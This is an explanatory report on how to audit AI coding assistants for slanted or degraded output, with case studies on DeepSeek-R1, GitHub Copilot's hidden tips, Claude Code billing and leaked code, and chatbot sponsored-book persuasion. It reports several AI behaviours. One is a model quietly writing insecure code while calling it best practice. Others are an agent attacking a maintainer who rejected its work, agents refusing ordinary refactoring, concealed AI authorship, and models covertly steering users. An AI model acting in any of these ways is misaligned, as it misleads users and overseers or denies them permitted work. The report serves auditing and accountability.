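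Real angry messages also tend to be vaguer and sloppier than calm ones, which alone can make the code worse. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models wrote more vulnerable code as prompts became less clear, complete and consistent. According to *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026), even tiny random changes like those from typos and autocomplete can affect security. An auditor who starts from a real user's furious message should write a calm version with the same details and gaps.

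In a finished product, the trigger may be something the company has stored about the user, such as a history of complaints. The auditor then needs separate accounts on the same plan, and should alternate between them so that heavy traffic affects both equally. Each account should send only hostile or only polite messages, since an insult stored in the assistant's memory could influence its answer to the next polite request. The same design works for the hypothetical travel app if one account has posted bad reviews of the company and the other has praised it.

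Sending hundreds of insults may break the product's rules. Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited sustained, needless cruelty towards its models since 12 November 2026, but Bennett notes that it exempts ordinary frustration, testing and research.

The auditor first scores the code automatically, using hidden test cases to check whether it works and a scanner to look for known security flaws. Scanners miss a lot, so a human expert should also review a sample. Before that review, the auditor has to remove explanations, greetings and comments, because they can reveal which version of the prompt was used. When Gupta and colleagues gave Gemini programming puzzles and told it about the developer's background, 65% of its answers contained a culturally specific greeting, such as "Namaste" for an Indian developer.

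The auditor should count refusals and unfinished answers separately. If a model refuses the riskiest tasks for one group, the code it does write for that group may look unusually safe.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the best-known evidence that a model writes less secure code for certain people. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January 2025. It ran the published model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

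One study used 50 coding tasks in ten security categories and added a description of the customer to the system prompt, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It tested each task in 121 configurations, including a plain one, and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model (50 × 121 × 5). A language model rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person had also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

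With the plain prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% were. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms (8.2 ÷ 19), which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%" in one place and "up to 50%" in another. Mentioning Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, or the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, also led to significantly less secure code.

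In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote secure code for handling PayPal payments when the prompt named no customer. When the prompt named a financial institution in Tibet as the customer, the model put secret values directly in the code, read the user's data in an unsafe way and produced a program that wasn't valid PHP, the language it was supposed to use. The answer still described the code as following "PayPal's best practices" and included no warning.

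A second example was a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site had a sign-up form and an admin panel, but no working login check, so anyone could open the panel and see sensitive user data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time, while a website for a football fan club had milder flaws. This comparison is much less rigorous than the main test, because CrowdStrike doesn't report how many times it ran either request and deliberately combined several triggers in the Uyghur prompt.

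DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases it wrote a detailed plan, then ended with a one-line refusal. The refusal must come from the model itself, because CrowdStrike used no outside filter. A refusal is at least visible to the user, unlike the security flaws in the payment code.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this purpose may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, which could then have affected its code. This would be a case of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated tasks.

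Some evidence supports the first half of this explanation. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven public models before and after post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour. In six of them, post-training shifted the model's geopolitical preferences in the direction associated with its developer's country or region. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, shifted the most, from neutral to strongly favourable towards China. The study didn't test code, so the step from political preference to insecure programs remains a guess.

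Some press coverage implied that DeepSeek adds the flaws deliberately, as in the VentureBeat headline *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, more carefully says that DeepSeek produces less secure code when prompts mention sensitive subjects.

CrowdStrike sells security products and links to them at the end of its report, so it gains when companies worry about insecure AI code. It published its method and the full list of descriptions, but it gives no p-values or margins of error for the results it calls significant. It also doesn't say whether the rating model could see the trigger words, which DeepSeek-R1 may have repeated in its code. A search found no reply from DeepSeek and no independent replication.

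The trigger in this study was political, and nobody obviously profited from the insecure code. But the list of customers also included eleven named companies, among them CrowdStrike itself, three other cybersecurity companies and three large technology companies. CrowdStrike didn't publish separate results for these companies, which would come closer to a commercial test, for example by showing whether a model writes worse code for its developer's competitors.

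### How many outputs a test needs

Differences of a few percentage points take a lot of outputs to detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates of vulnerable code in two conditions, the number of independent outputs needed in each is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to *power* of 80%, which means that the test will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For CrowdStrike's rates of 19% and 27.2%,

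*n* = 7.84 × (0.154 + 0.198) / 0.00672 ≈ 410

CrowdStrike had 250 outputs per configuration (50 tasks × 5). Even if these were all independent, the chance of detecting a difference between 19% for the plain prompt and 27.2% for Tibet would have been only about 59%. If the plain prompt also had 250 outputs, a simple test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. That would be fairly convincing for a single planned comparison, but with 120 descriptions to compare against the plain prompt, about six would reach the 5% level by luck. The Tibet figure also appears to be the largest in the study, and the largest of many noisy results usually overstates the real effect. The finding is still stronger than this one figure suggests, because several descriptions that offend the same government all shifted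 the results in the same direction.

The five repeats of each task are not independent. If a model always makes the same mistake in a particular payment form, asking five times reveals little more than asking once. Statisticians describe this with the correlation ρ between repeats, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. With *m* repeats per task,

effective number of outputs = total outputs / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

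If the correlation between repeats of the same task (ρ) is 0.5, CrowdStrike's 250 outputs are equivalent to 250/3, or about 83, independent outputs. To get the equivalent of 410 independent outputs, an auditor would need 1,230 outputs, or 246 tasks with five repeats each. If the budget only covers 1,000 requests, many tasks with two repeats each are usually better than a few tasks with twenty.

This correction is too harsh when both conditions use the same tasks, because hard tasks raise the rate of flaws in both, so much of the effect of difficulty cancels out when they are compared. But the trigger may affect some tasks more than others, such as payment forms more than file uploads, and repeating the payment form more times can't reveal that. The analysis should therefore compare the two conditions within each task, then check how consistent the gap is across tasks.

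Testing more triggers also requires more data. Gupta and colleagues compared 18 user descriptions with a neutral prompt. If none had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. Detecting CrowdStrike's gap at that stricter level would take about 770 independent outputs per condition instead of 410.

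Large effects take far fewer requests to detect. If a model refuses one group 45% of the time and everyone else 2% of the time, about twenty independent requests from each are usually enough to show the difference.

### When rudeness alone makes answers worse

Rude prompts can change a model's accuracy even when no company has anything to gain. The idea that rudeness helps became popular after *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite. The test had only 50 questions, so the gap amounts to two questions. When Dobariya and Kumar retested GPT-4o on the same questions in February 2026, it scored 82.6% with very rude prompts and 82.2% with very polite ones.

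A larger test in Dobariya and Kumar (2026), also titled *Mind Your Tone*, used 570 questions from 57 subjects and ran them ten times in each tone. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Flattering | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
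| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

It helps to include praise in the test as well as insults and threats, because emotional text of any kind may lower a model's accuracy. GPT-5-nano scored 11 points lower on threatening prompts than on neutral ones, but flattery also lowered its accuracy, by about as much as insults did. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did even worse when flattered than when threatened, which would be unlikely if the model were penalising hostility. An auditor who compared only the neutral and threatening prompts would miss this pattern and might conclude that GPT-5-nano penalises hostile users.

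The drop in GPT-5-nano's accuracy also depends on how the researchers ask the question. In their later study of answer length, Kumar and Dobariya told the models to reason step by step, and GPT-5-nano scored 86.9% with a threat and 86.4% with a neutral prompt. Across all four models, accuracy varied by less than three points between tones, while the length of the answers varied by up to 44%. The wording of the threats and insults had also changed, so step-by-step reasoning may not be the only reason the drop disappeared. Auditors should therefore test the product with the settings its customers use.

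Other studies mostly find small losses from rude prompts. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested GPT, Gemini and Llama models and found that very rude prompts scored lower than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, mostly by a small margin.

The effect may also differ between languages and build up over a conversation. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) collected 22,500 answers from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish, after a polite conversation, a rude one or none. In English, Llama 3 scored 0.639 out of 1 after a polite history and 0.578 after a rude one. In Hindi, DeepSeek's model did best after a rude history. The scores averaged eight automatic measures, such as readability and conciseness, none of which measured whether the answers were correct. These results are still a reason to test long conversations, since a user who has argued with an assistant for an hour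 may get different treatment from one who starts with an insult.

For code, the closest study is *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). It tested five public models, three of them versions of Meta's Llama, on programming tasks preceded by different kinds of persuasion. One version told the model that it had no choice, that the user would be watching and that there would be "some very negative consequences for you" if the work wasn't good enough. On LiveCodeBench, this threat led to significantly fewer correct programs and more security warnings than a plain request. The differences were small, at most about 0.3 standard deviations.

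In one pair of answers, Llama 3.1 responded to the plain request with a correct program and clear comments. After the threat, it wrote a shorter program with few comments and a logic error. A commercial motive is very unlikely, because the threat criticised no company and the researchers wrote all the instructions themselves, though out of context the result would look a lot like the hypothetical coding case. Deaconu and colleagues think the models may have learned from human writing that demanding language tends to go with certain styles of response.

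The effect didn't appear on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real bugs in existing software. This is closer to a coding assistant's usual work, so users may be less at risk than the puzzle results suggest. But results on this benchmark varied a lot between runs, and the main analysis used only the first. The security comparison also left out every failed fix, so it might have missed a small effect.

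Neither result is much evidence about the strongest current assistants, because all five models were older and publicly available. To measure the ordinary effect of rudeness on a current product, an auditor can compare the product with control models and with its own model accessed through the API, as in the tests for vendor favouritism.

### Users the model treats differently because of who they are

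A user may be disfavoured even when polite. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises earlier research in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered less accurately and truthfully when a short biography described the user as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States. Those models are old and the questions were multiple-choice, but the same thing could happen with code.

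Gupta and colleagues tested this with 1,055 LiveCodeBench puzzles. They told the model that it was assisting a developer from Brazil, India or Spain, who was a man, a woman or non-binary, with one or seven years of experience, giving 18 descriptions in total. They had tried five ways of presenting this information and chose the one that affected the model's language most reliably. That makes an effect easier to find, but the results may overstate the effect of a user mentioning their background in passing.

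Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6% of the puzzles with the neutral prompt and 66.0% on average with a description of the developer. All 18 descriptions scored lower, but only the result for a non-binary Indian developer with one year of experience remained significant after correction. With that description, Gemini failed 78 puzzles that it had solved with the neutral prompt and solved 40 that it had failed. McNemar's test with a continuity correction gives (78 − 40 − 1)²/118, or about 11.6, which is well above what chance would usually produce. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 0.51, which compares only the 118 puzzles where the outcomes differed. Across all the puzzles, the success rate was 64.0% with that description and 67.6% with the neutral prompt, so the ratio doesn't mean that the developer was half as likely to get a working program.

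With OpenAI's public model GPT-OSS-120B, every description appeared to raise the success rate, by 4.5 points on average. This is probably mostly an artefact of unfinished answers. Many of the model's answers broke off early, and the published percentages fit a calculation that counts these as wrong. The neutral prompt had 275 unfinished answers, while the descriptions averaged about 203 each. Among finished answers, the success rate was about 50% with the neutral prompt and 51% with the descriptions. The same mistake could lead a company to report that its critics get worse code when their sessions only time out more often.

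Gemini's code for less experienced developers also scored 5 to 10 points lower on a standard 100-point maintainability index. The paper's abstract calls the differences in maintainability negligible, but its detailed results label two of them large and most of the others for junior developers medium. Some of the gap may come from extra text in the developer's own language, which can distort the index. Gemini may also have adapted its code to help beginners. An auditor should decide before the test which differences count as worse, because a longer program with more explanation may suit a junior developer, while a security hole is worse for anyone.

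Security warnings showed no pattern by identity in either model. This is only weakly reassuring, because the puzzles gave the models few chances to write insecure code.

### Open hostility from AI systems

Two incidents from early 2026 are easy to mistake for retaliation. In January, reports described hostile replies from Yuanbao, an assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. In February, an AI agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected code it submitted.

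Users can see a hostile reply, but it is not evidence that the accompanying work was any worse. To test for that, someone would have to compare the code Yuanbao writes for polite and rude users on the same tasks. It is also hard to see how Tencent would gain from hostile replies, since insults tend to drive customers away.

The agent's attack is further from the definition, because the maintainer wasn't its user and hadn't asked it for anything. The agent attacked him publicly after he turned down its work. The incident is a reason to worry about what agents do when people obstruct them, but it isn't evidence that an assistant secretly gives its critics bad code.

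A search found no documented case of a company deliberately giving hostile users worse code. None of the studies above compared criticism of an assistant's own maker with the same criticism of a rival, so they could have missed a commercial version of the effect.

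## How to trace a suspicious output to its cause

A paired test can show that a hotel's name or a user's insult changes the output, but not whether anybody at the company wanted the change. To find that out, an investigator has to trace the output back to the instruction, rule or training that produced it. In the spring of 2026, outsiders did much of this work for two popular coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code.

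### From one odd output to its trigger

The investigator should first save the evidence, because a company can change its product within hours. GitHub switched off Copilot's promotional tips the same day a complaint about them spread. The evidence should include the exact input, the full output, the time, the product's version number, the account's plan, and a copy of the project and its history. A screenshot isn't enough, because a page can contain text that it doesn't display. If the complaint is about money, the investigator should also save the usage page and invoices.

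The investigator then tries to reproduce the effect in an empty project. A real project may hold thousands of files and years of recorded changes, any of which could be the trigger. If the effect still appears in the empty project, the cause is probably in the account, the product or the model. If it disappears, the investigator copies the original material back until the effect returns. A second person should try the same steps on another account, since companies often switch features on for only some customers.

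Suppose the effect returns with the project's history, which consists of 64 *commits* (recorded changes, each with a short message from the programmer). Testing them one by one could take 63 runs. It is much faster to test 32 of them together. If the effect appears, the trigger is among those 32, and otherwise it is among the rest. Each further run halves the number of suspects, from 32 to 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, so six runs are enough. In general,

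runs needed = log₂(number of suspects), rounded up

so 1,000 commits would take ten. The investigator can then halve the text of the commit message in the same way to find the words responsible.

Halving assumes that there is one trigger and that it works every time. If two words have an effect only together, splitting the text may separate them, and then neither half will produce the suspicious output. In that case, the investigator should start with the full text and remove small pieces in turn, leaving out each piece that makes no difference.

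An unreliable trigger requires repeated runs. If the trigger works half the time, five runs on the half that contains it will all produce clean output about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Over six rounds of halving, the chance of choosing the wrong half at least once is about 9%, if the trigger is equally likely to be in either half each time. With ten runs per round, that chance falls to about 0.3%.

After isolating the trigger, the investigator changes it slightly, for instance by putting it in lowercase. A simple text search in the product's software may miss the altered word, but a language model usually still recognizes it.

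Two searches can then show where the behaviour comes from. The first is for hidden markers in the output's raw text, the project's history and the installed program's files. The second is for the same wording in other people's projects, which shows how common the behaviour is and when it began.

Asking the company works best as the last step, because it may change the product as soon as it learns of the problem. An accusation works less well than specific questions about what the rule is for, when it started, whom it affected, and whether anyone pays for it.

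### Sorting the cause

Most explanations fall under one of four headings.

| Cause | Signs of it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | The output advertises a product, and its seller or the operator benefits | Products with no tie to the company get the same treatment |
| Enforcement of a business rule | The trigger matches a published condition, such as a charge for certain uses | The company never announced any such condition |
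| Bug | The behaviour has odd limits or affects people it has no reason to affect | It keeps favouring the same beneficiary, or returns after a fix |
| Side effect of training | The wording varies, and the effect remains when the auditor uses the model without the product | The wording is always identical, or the effect disappears outside the product |

The insecure code that CrowdStrike got from DeepSeek-R1 fits the last row, since it appeared without DeepSeek's app.

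A suspicious output can have both a deliberate and an accidental cause. For example, a programmer may write a promotional message on purpose, and a mistake may then show it to the wrong people. Calling this a bug explains why those people saw the message but not why it was written. A bug can also make money for a company, so the company's gain doesn't prove that it acted on purpose.

### GitHub Copilot's tips

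On 30 March 2026, Zach Manson, a software developer in Melbourne, found what looked like an advertisement in one of his team's pull requests. A colleague had asked Copilot to correct a typo. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026), Copilot did so and also added a line to the pull request's description. The line offered a way to "Quickly spin up Copilot coding agent tasks from anywhere" with Raycast, another company's program for launching apps and searching files.

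Manson asked about the ad on the programmers' forum Hacker News, where he posts as pavo-etc. Commenters in the discussion, *Copilot edited an ad into my PR*, suggested several causes. The colleague might have started the job from Raycast, which then added its own ad. Somebody might have hidden an instruction in the project or planted advertising in the model's training data. Or GitHub's own software might have inserted the line.

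The raw text of the pull request helped to decide between these. An HTML comment, which browsers don't display, came just before the tip and read "START COPILOT CODING AGENT TIPS". Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Is Now Injecting Ads Into Pull Requests On GitHub* quotes the report by Neowin, a technology news site, that drew attention to this comment. The link in the tip led to GitHub's own documentation. One person in the discussion had seen similar tips after asking Copilot for reviews without using Raycast. The exact sentence also appeared in about 11,000 pull requests, which suggests that it was stored text rather than wording generated by a model.

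A program from Raycast could in theory have written the same hidden comment, and Windows Central initially did not rule this out. GitHub staff then confirmed that the tips came from GitHub.

The Raycast tip also appeared on GitLab, a rival of GitHub, and at least one reader concluded that Raycast must be responsible. But another reader looked at the GitLab example and found that somebody had apparently imported it from GitHub. An investigator who finds the same text in a second place should check whether it was copied from the first.

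One published count covers the 11,000 pull requests that contained the Raycast sentence. The other, Neowin's 1.5 million, covers tips of every kind, and heise's *Advertisement or tip?* lists others for Slack, Microsoft Teams and several code editors. One commenter had found such tips from as early as May 2025. Another objected that Copilot had created the 1.5 million pull requests, so their users had at least chosen to let Copilot write them. Neither count measures how many human-written descriptions Copilot altered.

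GitHub's product announcements suggest that tips in other people's pull request descriptions were a small part of the total. According to a GitHub notice (2025), Copilot responded to a request for changes in October 2025 by opening a new pull request, and the user's own would "remain untouched" until the user accepted the changes. On 24 March 2026, GitHub announced that Copilot could now work directly on an existing pull request (*Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request*, 2026). Manson made his discovery six days later, so unless GitHub had introduced the change earlier for some customers, Copilot had had less than a week to put tips into other people's descriptions.

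GitHub's staff explained the tips in different ways. Tim Rogers, a product manager for Copilot, wrote on Hacker News that GitHub had included them in Copilot's own pull requests to teach developers new ways to use the tool. On reflection, he called this "the wrong judgement call". Martin Woodward, a GitHub vice president, wrote on X that the tips had been more or less acceptable in Copilot's own pull requests, but that "the behaviour became icky" once Copilot could work on any pull request. In an official statement, Woodward blamed a "programming logic issue" and denied that GitHub carries advertisements or plans to.

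These accounts are consistent if GitHub wrote the tips deliberately but didn't intend them to appear in descriptions written by people, and the timing supports this. However, the official statement mentions only the accident, so someone who read only that would not learn that GitHub had been adding promotional text to pull requests for months. Slashdot's summary wrongly applies Rogers's apology to the altered human descriptions. His words, as heise quotes them, were about tips in pull requests that Copilot had created.

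Nobody has shown that Raycast paid. One of its employees wrote in the discussion that the company "didn't know about it", and Windows Latest (2026) reports that Raycast's developers denied any advertising deal with Microsoft, which owns GitHub. heise concludes that Raycast apparently didn't commission the text. GitHub had its own reason to mention Raycast. The previous August, it had released an extension that lets people give Copilot tasks from inside Raycast (GitHub, 2025), so more use of the extension means more use of Copilot.

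This case is therefore best classified as promotion of GitHub's own product, which a mistake or oversight then spread to human authors' text. The colleague asked for a typo to be corrected and also got an advertisement, which was outside the request and stood to benefit GitHub. Disclosure is harder to judge because anyone could read the tip, but the text that marked it as Copilot's was invisible on the page. ITdaily's *GitHub removes hidden ads from Copilot* points out that the users themselves appeared to be advertising. There is no evidence that the tips affected the code.

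### Claude Code's unexpected charges

The second case is about what customers paid, so it falls outside the definition of manipulated output. But the customer traced the cause with the method of halving, and the case shows how a published business rule can go wrong.

Anthropic sells access to its models mainly through subscriptions, which have a fixed monthly price and usage limits, and through its API, where customers pay for each request. In early 2026, many subscribers were connecting their accounts to OpenClaw, free software that runs AI agents around the clock. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that Anthropic ended this in April. According to an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), subscriptions stopped covering outside agent programs ("third-party harnesses") on 4 April. Subscribers who wanted to keep using them had to pay through the API or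 buy "extra usage".

Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that Anthropic had not designed its subscriptions for the way these tools use the models, and that it was prioritising customers of its own products and API. A capacity problem is plausible, since an agent can work all night. Anthropic also had a competitive interest, because the policy favoured Claude Code over outside tools, and OpenAI had hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger. But Anthropic announced the charge, so customers could decide whether to pay it or leave.

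On 25 April, a customer called sasha-id reported on Claude Code's public issue page that the tool had used up $200.98 of paid extra usage, although the account showed 86% of the week's allowance still available. Arthur's blog post *When Your Coding Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision* describes how sasha-id copied the project and kept narrowing down the commit messages until a single name remained, HERMES.md. An empty project was then enough to reproduce the problem.

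| Content of the test project | Result |
|---|---|
| Commit message "add HERMES.md" | Request went to extra usage |
| Commit message "add hermes.md" | Subscription covered it |
| Commit message "add HERMES.txt" | Subscription covered it |
| Commit message "add AGENTS.md" | Subscription covered it |
| A file named HERMES.md, with an unrelated commit message | Subscription covered it |

The pattern strongly suggests an exact text search that included commit messages but not file names. Claude Code puts a summary of the project's recent history in front of the user's request, so a few words from an old commit message can reach Anthropic's servers with every request. Hermes is also the name of an agent program similar to OpenClaw, which is a likely reason for the search.

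To avoid a charge, an investigator should run the test from an account without extra credit and check the usage page afterwards. Such an account returns an error about being out of extra usage, while an account with credit may be charged.

Similar reports about OpenClaw followed on about 30 April, after the programmer Theo Browne posted about it. One person created an empty project, put a line in OpenClaw's data format into a commit message and typed "hi". Claude Code disconnected immediately, and the session's usage jumped to 100%. Another person paid $0.20 for the same one-word message, and several others saw nothing unusual. Anthropic may have applied the rule to only some accounts or changed it while people were testing. The billing rule alone doesn't easily explain the jump to 100%, because moving a request to extra usage should not use any of the subscription's allowance.

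Some people were also suspicious because Claude said it had never heard of OpenClaw. An innocent explanation is that a model's training text ends on a certain date, so the model won't recognise a product that became known later unless it searches the web.

Anthropic attributed the HERMES.md charges to a bug in its detection of outside programs and in the way Claude Code adds a project's history to the prompt. That explanation fits the table well. A company that wanted to overcharge ordinary customers would be unlikely to choose a trigger that so few of them would ever write and that didn't work in lowercase. So the cause was a deliberate rule with a faulty test of whom it applied to. The announced policy covered people who ran outside agents, but sasha-id was charged for using Claude Code itself.

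The rule's design made the error much more expensive because the software moved the request to a paid account without notice. If it had refused the request and given a reason, a wrongly flagged customer would have noticed immediately. Arthur suggests separating detection from billing and keeping a log that customers can check, which would also have saved sasha-id the search.

The source code leaked a few weeks earlier contains a more precise check, which can attach a code to each request to prove that it came from the genuine Claude Code program. But this might not have been enough to enforce the policy, because an outside agent can run the genuine program, and Anthropic could switch the check off remotely.

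Anthropic's support service first refused a refund, replying that it could not compensate customers for "technical errors that result in incorrect billing routing". Many readers suspected that a language model had written the reply, though one argued that it was a standard text from a human agent. After the case attracted wide attention, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team who posts as trq_, promised everyone affected a full refund and extra credit equal to a month's subscription. He said that the support process could not pass such a complex bug on to the engineers.

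Arthur writes that Anthropic issued the refunds days later, and Everything PR, a public-relations news site, also reports that Anthropic kept its promise. Neither gives the number of customers refunded or the total amount. Another Everything PR article criticises Anthropic for acknowledging the bug without disclosing how the detection worked, how widely it applied or what would happen to it. Without that information, customers who never noticed an odd charge can't easily tell whether they were affected.

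Anthropic has since changed the policy. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), the company allowed outside agents on paid plans again in May, with a separate monthly credit. The programmer Simon Willison reports that later in the year, subscribers on the $100, $200 and $500 plans got API credits worth as much as their monthly payment. Repeating sasha-id's test today and finding nothing would therefore not show that the original report was wrong.

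Arthur describes another fault in Claude Code that affected the work itself. Whenever Claude Code read a file, it added a reminder to consider whether the file was malware. The reminder included an instruction that the model "MUST refuse to improve or augment the code", without limiting this to malware. In April, a user who was reorganising ordinary server software reported that the helper agents refused about half the time. Some quoted the reminder as their reason, and the user found the same text inside the installed program. A badly worded safety instruction is a much better explanation than retaliation against a competitor, because the reminder appeared with every file and nobody gained from the refusals. If the refusals had happened only to a competitor's engineers, they would have looked a lot like retaliation.

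### What leaked source code can establish

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code by packaging the program with a file from which anyone could recover the readable original. The leak is much better evidence than a reposted system prompt, because Anthropic distributed the file itself.

The files contain the program that runs on the customer's computer, not the software on Anthropic's servers. Many features can also be switched on or off remotely, so finding one in the code doesn't establish who had it. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports on two of the discoveries below. Anthropic didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

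| Feature | What the code does | Who had it | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake tool definitions | Asks Anthropic's server to add descriptions of tools that don't exist | Some customers at most, depending on a remote switch | That it made anyone's code worse |
| Concealment of AI authorship | Tells the model not to mention Claude Code or internal names | Anthropic's employees, because the customers' version leaves it out | How many public projects received such code |
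| Detection of frustration | Looks for swear words and phrases such as "this sucks", and appears to log them | Apparently customers generally | That it changed the answers |

The fake tools have the clearest commercial purpose. A rival can record Claude Code's traffic and use it to train its own model, a practice called *distillation*. If the recordings describe tools that don't exist, the rival's model will learn to call them. Claude Code requests the fake tools only in its command-line version, when it is connected directly to Anthropic and Anthropic has enabled the feature both in the program and remotely.

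The feature targets rivals, but an ordinary customer's model could receive the same false descriptions. Agents choose tools by their descriptions, so this could affect ordinary work. To check, an auditor could give Claude Code the same tasks with and without the setting that turns off its experimental features. A difference in the results would be only a first clue, because that setting turns off other features too.

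The concealment feature is for Anthropic's own staff. Scientific American describes code that removes Anthropic's names when someone uses the tool in public projects, so that the result seems to be entirely human work. The magazine quotes the independent developer Alex Kim, who calls the feature "a one-way door" because users can force it on but not off. He accepts hiding internal code names but objects to an AI that pretends to be human. In the discussion that pavo-etc started, several customers complained of the reverse, that Claude Code lists itself as a co-author of their work unless they turn this off. The feature could mislead the maintainers who receive code from Anthropic's employees, rather than the users who asked for the code.

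Frustration detection is closest to the hypothetical coding case, because a company has to recognise angry customers before it can treat them differently. The program checks for a fixed list of words and phrases, which takes almost no computation. Kim told Scientific American that the result doesn't affect the model's responses and only helps Anthropic see whether a new version annoys people more. That is a reasonable reading of the leaked program, but Kim couldn't see what happens to the log on Anthropic's servers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warns that companies can later use such a signal for another purpose without users' knowledge or consent.

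The word list includes "awful" but not "dreadful", and a language model should react to the two words in almost the same way. After checking that the current version still uses the same list, an auditor could send the same coding tasks from two sets of accounts, adding "this is awful" to the requests from one set and "this is dreadful" to those from the other. If the first set consistently got less secure code, the detector would be a much more likely cause than the model's general reaction to rudeness.

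## Whether users and automated detectors notice, and what users can do

Customers exposed GitHub's tips after seeing an odd line of text, and Anthropic's unexpected charges after seeing a bill. But a slanted recommendation usually looks like any other, and most people in experiments don't notice it. Automated detectors catch more, but they raise so many false alarms that they are hard to use on ordinary output.

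### What shoppers noticed

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether people notice commercial steering. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. The software secretly designated a random fifth of the books it showed them as sponsored, so choosing at random would have produced a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

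Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others used a chatbot that ran on one of five models: DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2.

| Condition | How the software promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Put them at the top of the results, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placement only | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
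| Chatbot, persuasion | Told the model to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, labelled persuasion | The same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | Told the model to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from search to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a very large difference. The five models didn't differ significantly.

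The 17.9% detection score is an average, not the share of participants who noticed the promotion. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who had then named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Everyone else scored zero. In the persuasion condition, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored (0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179). Participants who noticed the promotion were usually right about which books were sponsored, but more than three quarters never noticed it.

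When the model concealed its aim, only 14.6% of participants reported bias. Judging from the published scores, roughly one in ten reported bias even in the two conditions without persuasion, where guesses about which books were sponsored were close to chance. Concealment reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 20.5 percentage points, but that share was still almost twice as high as with the search page.

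The score of 35.1% in the labelled condition seems surprisingly low given that every sponsored book carried a label. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's behaviour. Some may also not have counted open advertising as bias when they answered.

The models promoted sponsored books partly by describing the others less favorably. In the persuasion condition, they wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book. They were also 55 percentage points more likely to attach a warning or reservation to the other books, and 42 points more likely to describe them in a flat, perfunctory way. Warnings and flat descriptions predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did, but this is only a correlation because the models chose their own tactics. Outright false claims were rare. A suspicious user should therefore read what the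 assistant says about the options it doesn't recommend. This works less well against concealed persuasion, where the gap in flat descriptions shrank to 8 points.

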